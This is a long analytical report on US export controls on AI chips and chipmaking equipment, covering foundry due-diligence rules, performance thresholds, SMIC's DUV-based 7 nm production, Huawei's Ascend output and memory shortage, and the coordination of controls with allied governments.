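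The rule works because practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. A foundry could in principle ignore the rule, but it would risk losing its American customers and its supply of spare parts and new machines. BIS has since used the same mechanism elsewhere, notably in its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024).

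According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An AI chip made in Taiwan can therefore be subject to US rules wherever it is going, even if BIS requires no licence for that destination. The November rule also removes the de minimis threshold for chips that will serve Chinese-owned companies through data centres abroad. A seller who knows of such a use can no longer treat a foreign-made machine as outside American law on the grounds that American chips make up only a fifth of its value.

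### When the foundry does not know what it is making

These rules assume that the foundry knows it is making a controlled chip. A foundry receives a layout of the shapes to print in each layer, and it can make the chip without knowing how many operations per second it will perform. The foundry can ask the customer, but the customer may lie. TSMC, for example, produced chiplets for a company that turned out to be fronting for Huawei.

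BIS responded in January 2025 with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports in *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025) that foundries had to comply from 31 January, about two weeks after publication. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. Unless it can show otherwise, it must obtain any licence such a chip would need.

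As BIS set out the rule, a foundry could rebut the presumption in three ways:

- An approved or authorised designer states that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

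A statement from the final customer is not enough.

BIS chose transistors because a foundry can estimate their number without trusting anyone. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 150 million, a die of 100 square millimetres has at most 15 billion transistors, which is well under the limit. A die of 220 square millimetres could have 33 billion, which is over it. But designers rarely fill the silicon, so the foundry may use its design-checking software to make a closer estimate from the layout file. It may find only 27 billion.

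Where a chip is packaged matters because the limit applies to the finished package. A foundry that ships bare dies cannot tell whether the customer will use them separately or join four of them into one large processor. If the foundry or a trusted company does the packaging, that company can see the total for the finished package.

The other way to rebut the presumption depends on who the designer is. BIS keeps a list of approved designers. It also created a temporary "authorised" status for firms based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, as long as they have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the temporary status by moving the deadline for applying for full approval from 13 April to 31 December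 2026. BIS said it needed the extra months partly to process the applications. After the new deadline, applicants may keep the authorised status for only 180 days.

The November 2026 rule stops foundries from using a chip's transistor count to rebut the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*). In those cases, the foundry can rebut the presumption only through the designer's approved or authorised status.

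In one account of the scheme that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop, Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide a processor into pieces that each stay below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. BIS itself describes its aim more generally as gaining oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

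The change also affects chips that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a phone processor with 20 billion transistors and has it made in Taiwan. Before November, the foundry could package the chip and clear it by its transistor count. Now the foundry must presume that the phone processor is a data-centre AI chip and seek a licence, unless BIS has approved the designer. A start-up in Singapore that designs a chip for cars has the same problem. According to 이, most of the designers that used the transistor count were small and medium-sized firms without approved status, so much of the burden probably falls on firms with the least legal staff. Korean suppliers may also lose business, because six of the 24 packaging companies on the BIS list are Korean, including Samsung.

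### A sharp line or a vague one

The H20 shows the problem with a sharp threshold. Once BIS publishes a number, a chip company can design the best product that stays under it, and has a strong commercial reason to do so. This is legal and arguably what a threshold is for, since it lets companies sell the chips that officials don't consider dangerous. Designing to the threshold defeats the purpose of the controls only when the threshold measures the wrong property, as happened with link speed in 2022 and to some extent with arithmetic speed after 2023.

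The alternative is to keep the limit vague, as the April 2025 letter to Nvidia did with the words "combination thereof". An engineer planning a chip with slightly slower memory and much slower links could not tell from that phrase whether it needed a licence. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS increasingly uses such "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on a company by privately notifying it of a risk. The letters are fast and leave little time for stockpiling, but they also hurt companies that have followed the published rules. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge over the H20, which Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes as part of a product line explicitly designed to comply with earlier restrictions.

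Even 3A090 is partly vague. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers do not design or market them for data centres, which spares many gaming cards. But software can account for part of the difference between a gaming card and a data-centre chip. Gupta and colleagues report that Nvidia used its drivers to stop its RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, and that the start-up Tiny Corp. published a modified driver in 2024 that removed the block. The RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800, so the exemption does not cover it, but a similar modification could make exempt cards more useful in a data centre.

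A sharp line also ages in a way that has nothing to do with evasion. The 4,800 figure has stayed the same since 2022, while chips have become much faster. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the B30A, a chip Nvidia was planning for China, would have more than 12 times the processing power of the H20. That puts it at about 30,000 TPP, and the full-strength B300 at about 60,000. The threshold was 30 per cent of the best Nvidia chip's TPP in 2022 and only 8 per cent in 2025. If BIS leaves the line alone, the control becomes stricter every year relative to the best chips and starts to catch more ordinary products. BIS allowed for this in the foundry rule, where the transistor limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text printed in February 2025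 does not say what happens in 2028.)

The January 2026 rule on sales to China tries to address several of these problems. It allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment, so the exporter's datasheet is no longer sufficient. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents a company from qualifying by designing a new chip just below the limits. The TPP limit is still close to the performance of existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, performs about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of about 20,900.

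A limit on individual chips cannot restrict how many of them a customer connects. IFP expected the B30A to have half the performance of the B300 at about half the price, and calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. IFP opposes such sales, and its estimate rests on reported specifications for a chip that Nvidia had not released. But the reasoning applies to any chip that is weaker and proportionately cheaper. Once officials have decided to permit such a chip, the density test does not help them, and they need a limit on quantity. BIS included one in January 2026, the cap tied to American shipments. In November it set a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, on the computing that a data centre may provide to Chinese-owned companies without a licence.

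## Controls on chipmaking equipment and what China can make without it

Performance thresholds limit which chips China can buy, but a Chinese company can design a chip and have a Chinese foundry make it. To limit such production, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of the machines a foundry needs.

Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly than controls on chips. Blocking a shipment of 1,000 AI chips immediately leaves the buyer 1,000 chips short. Blocking a lithography machine changes little at first, because the factory keeps running the machines it already has. But the factory loses a machine that could have printed chips for a decade or more, including chips not yet designed.

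A delay in controlling chipmaking tools has lasting effects, because a machine that arrives a week before the rule takes effect keeps producing for as long as its owner can find parts and people to repair it. A stockpile of memory chips, by contrast, runs out as each chip goes into a single product.

### What the controls cover

Export bans have kept EUV machines out of China since ASML introduced them, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. ASML may sell DUV machines there, though not the best ones. The restriction is based on overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts the limit at 1.5 nanometres, while the best machines now achieve less than 1.

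The American rule of October 2022 required a licence for equipment going to Chinese plants that made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or memory chips beyond certain limits. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support those plants. This had a faster effect than any ban on machines, as American toolmakers began withdrawing their engineers within days. Later rules listed more etching, deposition and inspection tools, and in December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory.

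Much of the trade remains legal, including ASML's sales of less accurate DUV machines, and owners of older machines can still get many parts and repairs. The MATCH Act would narrow this trade. Older factories are hard to keep separate from advanced ones because they use many of the same tools. A machine that deposits films on 28 nm wafers can often do so on 7 nm wafers. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, cites a CSIS finding that SMIC relieved a major bottleneck in its 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition and other tools.

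### Printing fine lines without EUV

A simple formula gives the finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ depends on how good the process is but cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which is why engineers call them immersion machines. Their smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nanometres, so the centres of neighbouring lines have to be at least 72 nanometres apart, and factories usually stay nearer 80. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, could in theory print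 lines whose centres are about 20 nanometres apart.

SMIC's best process has features only about 32 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor and worked out how SMIC probably made its fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors. The method is self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. A DUV machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart, and an etching tool transfers them into a temporary layer.
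2. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a wall on each side of every line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. There are now two walls for every line, 64 nanometres apart on average.
5. The factory treats the walls as new lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.
6. Further exposures cut the long lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

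An EUV machine could print lines at that spacing in a single exposure. With DUV, the factory has to run each wafer through many more machines, so it needs more tools and time for the same output. Deposition and etching tools do much of the extra work, so controls on them matter more than they would in a factory with EUV. Any unevenness in the deposited film also becomes an error in line width.

Alignment is another difficulty. The walls form in the right place by themselves, but the cuts in step 6 have to land on the right lines. Other layers have irregular shapes that suit a different method, in which the factory prints part of the pattern, etches it, and prints the rest in between. If the lines and gaps in such a layer are each 16 nanometres wide and the second exposure slips by 3 nanometres, one gap shrinks to 13 and its neighbour grows to 19. Independent errors also accumulate. Three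 exposures each off by 1.5 nanometres typically produce a combined error of about 2.6 nanometres, compared with 1.7 for machines accurate to 1 nanometre.

Extra steps also lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each extra sequence of steps spoiled only one chip in 100, 20 extra sequences would spoil about 18 in 100.

Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's process with N6, an improved 7 nm process from TSMC, which can buy any tool it wants. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 108 million. But SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC needs only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC has matched N6 on density but not on cost or maturity.

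### How far SMIC has come

SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022. It made the processor for Huawei's 2023 comeback phone on an improved 7 nm process called N+2, and the Kirin 9030 for Huawei's Mate 80 phones on a process called N+3. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI computing, still describes N+3 as SMIC's leading process in mass production.

SMIC's N+3 falls well short of a 5 nm process, though people often call it one. Heise quotes TechInsights as finding that it "still scales significantly worse" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The finest wires in N+3 are closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop chips (32.5 nanometres against 36), but Ahmad and Wagner call that a cherry-picked measure because those wires only make connections over very short distances. They also found that Apple's low-power processor core is 20 per cent faster than Huawei's best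 core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's first 5 nm process, which dates from 2020. Without EUV, this step would be harder than the last because more layers would need quadruple patterning. TSMC is also advancing, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

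Yield is much less certain than density, because nobody can measure it by cutting open a chip. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50 per cent at 7 nm, against 90 per cent for TSMC. Before full production, a Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki forecast a yield of only about 30 per cent for SMIC's 5 nm process, at a price 50 per cent above TSMC's.

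Yield figures are hard to interpret without the size of the chip, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors working would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies in Ascend, its line of AI chips. The 2025 model, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 model, the 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent.

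Estimates of how many wafers China can process also differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called its estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, gave fewer than 20,000 wafers for the whole country in February, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis's figure is for capacity and TrendForce's is for output, which can explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

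Even the low figure would be enough for Huawei's AI chips in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35 per cent yield, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just over a million Ascend 950s in 2026. That would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or perhaps 4,500 allowing for packaging losses.

But other customers want the remaining wafers. Huawei's phones need tens of millions of processors a year, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe capacity as a more immediate limit on China's AI chip companies than design skill. This is probably true of small firms with low priority for wafers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and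 was raising prices.

SMIC's revenue reached another record of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but this is weak evidence about its production of advanced chips. According to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, the AI-related products that SMIC credited for the record included specialty memory and controller chips, which do not need a 7 nm process.

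SMIC is also losing its monopoly on 7 nm production in China. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, has reportedly started making 7 nm chips on a small scale, and Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders. Restrictions on SMIC alone will have less effect as this knowledge spreads.

### What China bought before the rules took effect

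Governments usually announce tool controls before enforcing them, and buyers use the interval to stockpile. The Dutch government said in March 2023 that it would require licences for the better DUV machines, and the requirement took effect that September. ASML's annual reports show sales to China of €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, and the machines are now in Chinese factories. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill once customers elsewhere postponed theirs.

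Chinese firms bought memory the same way. According to Epoch AI, they accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the December controls took effect. Each stack held 16 gigabytes, and an Ascend 910C uses 128 gigabytes, so the stockpile could supply at most 1.6 million of those chips.

Huawei also needed logic dies, and it got many of them from TSMC despite the American restrictions. The orders were in the name of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Analysts later took apart a Huawei processor and found a die that matched Sophgo's order. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. TSMC says it followed the rules, and Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the purchases through Sophgo totaled roughly $500 million.

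TSMC reportedly made about 2 million dies for Huawei. Each 910C needs two, so that is enough for a million chips, although Zafar's headline gives a figure of about 750,000. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made 200,000 of the older 910B in all of 2024, so the TSMC dies were enough for several years of output at that rate. Huawei's 2025 production is a poor guide to what SMIC could make, because a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C.

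### The memory shortage

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and its estimate of Huawei's production that year depends heavily on where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left over from earlier purchases |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
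| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 1.5 million total matches a figure the *Wall Street Journal* reported for Huawei's plans. The breakdown is less certain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

Huawei designed the 950 around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR and 950DT have the same computing dies, but the PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, while the DT's moves 4. Huawei intends the PR for reading a user's prompt, where memory speed matters less, and saves the scarce HBM for the DT, which is better at writing the answer.

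By autumn the shortage had pushed up prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM.

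CXMT is China's main hope of replacing foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's progress in ordinary memory makes such growth plausible, but Chinese HBM is still about two generations behind the best. HBM is also made by stacking memory chips, and one bad layer can ruin a stack, wasting the good chips in it.

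*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the current standard. A conference paper can show that the design works, but not that anyone can mass-produce it.

### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The 950DT reached customers late in 2026. The first data centre built with it, intended for customers abroad, began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The table compares the 950DT with Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and B300 from 2025, with speeds in trillions of operations per second.

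| | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| Speed at 4 bits | 2,000 | not supported | 13,500 |
| Memory (GB) | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |

Epoch AI describes Nvidia's B300 as roughly seven times as powerful as the Ascend, but that ratio is for 4-bit numbers, for which Nvidia optimised the chip. The B300 is about four and a half times as fast at 8 bits and has twice the memory bandwidth. The Ascend is therefore more competitive at generating text for users than at training. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000 under the American formula, so China now makes a chip too powerful to import without a licence.

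Price used to be one of Huawei's advantages. Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT would cost about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, which would give them equal memory bandwidth per dollar. At the price reported in September, the B300 offers almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much larger in total computing capacity than per chip, because Nvidia also makes more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, almost four times as many as Huawei. Measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity, Nvidia's estimated output is 23 million and Huawei's is 880,000. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of the estimate most favourable to Huawei. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, that figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

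H100-equivalents measure arithmetic but not memory, so these figures understate Huawei's capability for some work. They also leave out software, which makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because developers find its programming tools less reliable than Nvidia's. Nvidia supplies the whole world, so its output is not a measure of what China needs.

Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reported that the chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second. That is more bandwidth than the B300 has. But each 960DT needs twice as much memory as a full 950DT, so Huawei can make only half as many from the same supply of memory.

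Epoch AI expects memory to matter less and the weakness of each chip to matter more from 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. The chips are weak because SMIC lacks the lithography machines for a more advanced process.

### China's attempts to get past DUV

China has at least two known EUV efforts. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes one at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, which has reportedly built a complete machine with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. When news of the machine came out in December 2025, it could reportedly produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The prototype is also hard to reproduce because few older ASML machines are available for parts.

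In the other effort, which is public, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026 that it says is 90 per cent Chinese-made. It produces about 15 watts, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). Each exposure takes about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250. Less than half a watt would reach the wafer after losses in the mirrors.

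Langdao's product page, as reported in EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), lists a 1,000-watt driving laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. At the same efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a driving laser of almost 17 kilowatts. A factory also needs a source that runs for months, and 100 hours is only about four days.

The light source is also only one part of the machine. Langdao would still need a partner with mirrors, a stage that moves the wafer with sub-nanometre accuracy, and a way to keep tin droplets from dirtying the optics. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions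 are pointless. Another points out that state-funded projects have to show results. Both are South Korean academics, and forecasts about Chinese technology have been wrong before, but the figures for power and running time support their caution.

Progress with DUV may matter sooner. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion machines and is moving towards limited commercial use. Heise rates Chinese lithography as good enough for 28 nm, so these machines would not immediately replace ASML's at SMIC's most advanced plants. But if the Chinese machines' alignment improves, China could keep expanding 7 nm production even if ASML stopped all sales to it.

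Chinese toolmakers are further along in other steps. CSIS reports that their share of the home market rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and that they supply 40 per cent of etching and thin-film deposition equipment. CSIS thinks these gains probably come mostly from older nodes.

Huawei also plans to avoid the need for finer lines by stacking chips. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and joins them face to face with tiny copper pads, which fits more transistors over the same area. Huawei is using it in a phone processor in 2026 but does not plan an AI chip with it until 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are smaller and produce less heat. Stacking also raises the failure rate, because a defect in either die can ruin the stack. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, compared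 with about 1 per cent of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies.

Most of the tools for joining the layers are outside the export controls. According to Epoch AI, these include the machines that align and bond whole wafers, made mainly by the Austrian company EV Group, and those that bond single dies, made by the Dutch company Besi and by Applied Materials. The tools that fill the vertical connections with metal are controlled. An American machine for etching those connections is also controlled, but its Japanese equivalent is not. Chinese demand for bonding machines appears to be rising. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. If governments restrict these machines later, the ones already delivered will keep working, as the DUV machines have.

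## How allied governments were brought in

For the tool controls to work, the United States must either persuade other toolmaking countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to block sales, or restrict those countries' companies through its own rules. It has tried both since 2019.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others, and one objection could block the sale.

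CoCom had no treaty behind it, so each government enforced the lists under its own law, some more carefully than others. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could cut submarine propellers, and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The export papers described the equipment as a simpler type that CoCom allowed. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had made Soviet submarines harder to hear, although the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. In 1988 Congress passed a law that shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm out of the American market for three years. CoCom's members had a common enemy and a formal veto, but enforcement still came to rely on the threat of losing American customers.

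CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It has 42 members, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. Russia has been a member from the start, but China and Taiwan do not belong. The members agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides whether to license its own exports, and other members cannot veto them.

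Neither CoCom nor the Wassenaar Arrangement could have been used to impose the chip controls. CoCom no longer existed, and reviving it would have required its former members to agree that China was an adversary as the Soviet Union had been. In Wassenaar, Russia can block any addition to the control lists. Even if a machine is listed, a member may still license its export to a Chinese buyer. The arrangement also does not bind Taiwan or its foundries.

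The Wassenaar lists still helped in one important case, that of EUV machines. The lists already covered them, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship one, and the Dutch government could stop a sale without passing a new law.

### Why an ally is tempted to sell

Backfilling is a problem even among governments that all want to deny China the equipment. Suppose two allied countries each have a company that makes a certain etching machine. If both countries withhold it from China, each gets a payoff of 5, mostly in security. If both sell, each gets 4, because the revenue doesn't quite offset the lost security. If only one sells, it takes the whole market and gets 7, while the other loses its sales, gains no security and gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

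The table shows what one country gets from each choice, first without a penalty and then with a penalty on any country that sells.

| Penalty on selling | Other withholds: withhold / sell | Other sells: withhold / sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 7 | 0 / 4 |
| 3 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| 5 | 5 / 2 | 0 / −1 |

Without a penalty, each country does better by selling, whether the other withholds (7 instead of 5) or sells (4 instead of 0). Both therefore sell and get 4 each, though they would get 5 each if both withheld.

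With a penalty of 3, a country does best by making the same choice as the other. If both withhold, neither gains by selling. Joint withholding is therefore stable but not guaranteed, because both will sell if each expects the other to. Governments in this position need to be able to see and trust each other's controls. Once the penalty exceeds 4, withholding is the best choice whatever the other country does, and trust no longer matters. A reward for withholding would change the choices in the same way as a penalty of the same size.

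By acting first in October 2022, the United States gave its allies the strongest incentive to stay out of the controls. American toolmakers had already withdrawn from China's advanced plants, so in the game an ally with a competing product would receive a payoff of 7 for selling to those plants and 5 for joining the controls. A penalty for selling would have to exceed 2 to change that choice.

The game describes etching and deposition tools well, because American and Japanese companies compete for the same orders. It fits EUV machines less well, because if the Netherlands withholds one, the Dutch lose revenue but nobody else can take the order. That may help explain why the first agreement between Washington and an ally concerned EUV.

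### From one withheld licence to matching rules

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers instead bought DUV machines, which were not yet restricted. IO+ reports that they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 of the machines are probably running in Chinese factories.

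Persuading two governments to adopt general rules was harder than applying quiet pressure over one machine from one company. After the October 2022 rule, American, Dutch and Japanese officials negotiated for months and reached an understanding in January 2023. None of the three governments published the terms, so outsiders can judge the understanding only by the rules that followed.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its licensing list in July 2023. The rule did not name China but left it out of the 42 friendly countries and territories that got simpler licensing. The Dutch rules that September omitted two older immersion DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States restricted those models a few weeks later by claiming authority over machines with American parts.

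In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licensing to two ASML lithography models that Washington already controlled. Reuters described this as aligning Dutch rules with restrictions that Washington had imposed unilaterally. The main change was that ASML now applied to The Hague for licenses instead of Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* gives the same motive for a later Dutch rule on measuring and inspection machines, which took effect in April 2025. China's commerce ministry described this kind of alignment as coercion. The Dutch government acted under pressure, but it also regained the power to decide individual cases, which it values in itself.

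In December 2024, a new US rule made this a general bargain. It extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the understanding that they ran comparable controls of their own. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempted.

The bargain left a large gap in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (June 2026) reports that American companies may not maintain tools in China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, even for machines they would no longer be allowed to sell. The Biden administration had been trying to close this gap for years. In April 2024 it was sending a delegation to the Netherlands that included Alan Estevez, then head of BIS (Fortune, 2024).

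The Trump administration was blunter. Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling", and threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands and Japan did not comply. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports the threat but notes that the Dutch had tightened their rules several times.

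### Allied factories inside China

South Korea and Taiwan were also worried because their companies own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. If BIS had applied the 2022 rule strictly to these factories, they would have struggled to get American tools and spare parts, which would have hurt the firms whose cooperation the United States needed most.

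BIS first gave them temporary permission. In 2023 it granted the two Korean companies an open-ended status called "validated end user", which let them import approved American equipment without a licence for each shipment. TSMC's plant had a similar privilege. In the summer of 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from all three at the end of the year, then gave them annual licences for 2026.

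The annual licences kept the factories running, but they also let Washington ask for something in return each year. A company that plans a production line ten years ahead can rely much less on a one-year licence than on an open-ended status. Governments deciding whether to align with American rules could see from the episode that Washington could take back an exemption it had granted.

### Allies as customers: the AI Diffusion Rule

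Controls on chipmaking tools involve allies mainly because their companies supply those tools. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with allies as buyers of advanced chips and sorted every country into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for buying advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
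| 2 | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore | Limits on quantity |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Applications normally refused |

The basic limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. That was roughly half the chips in one very large AI data centre of the time. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it.

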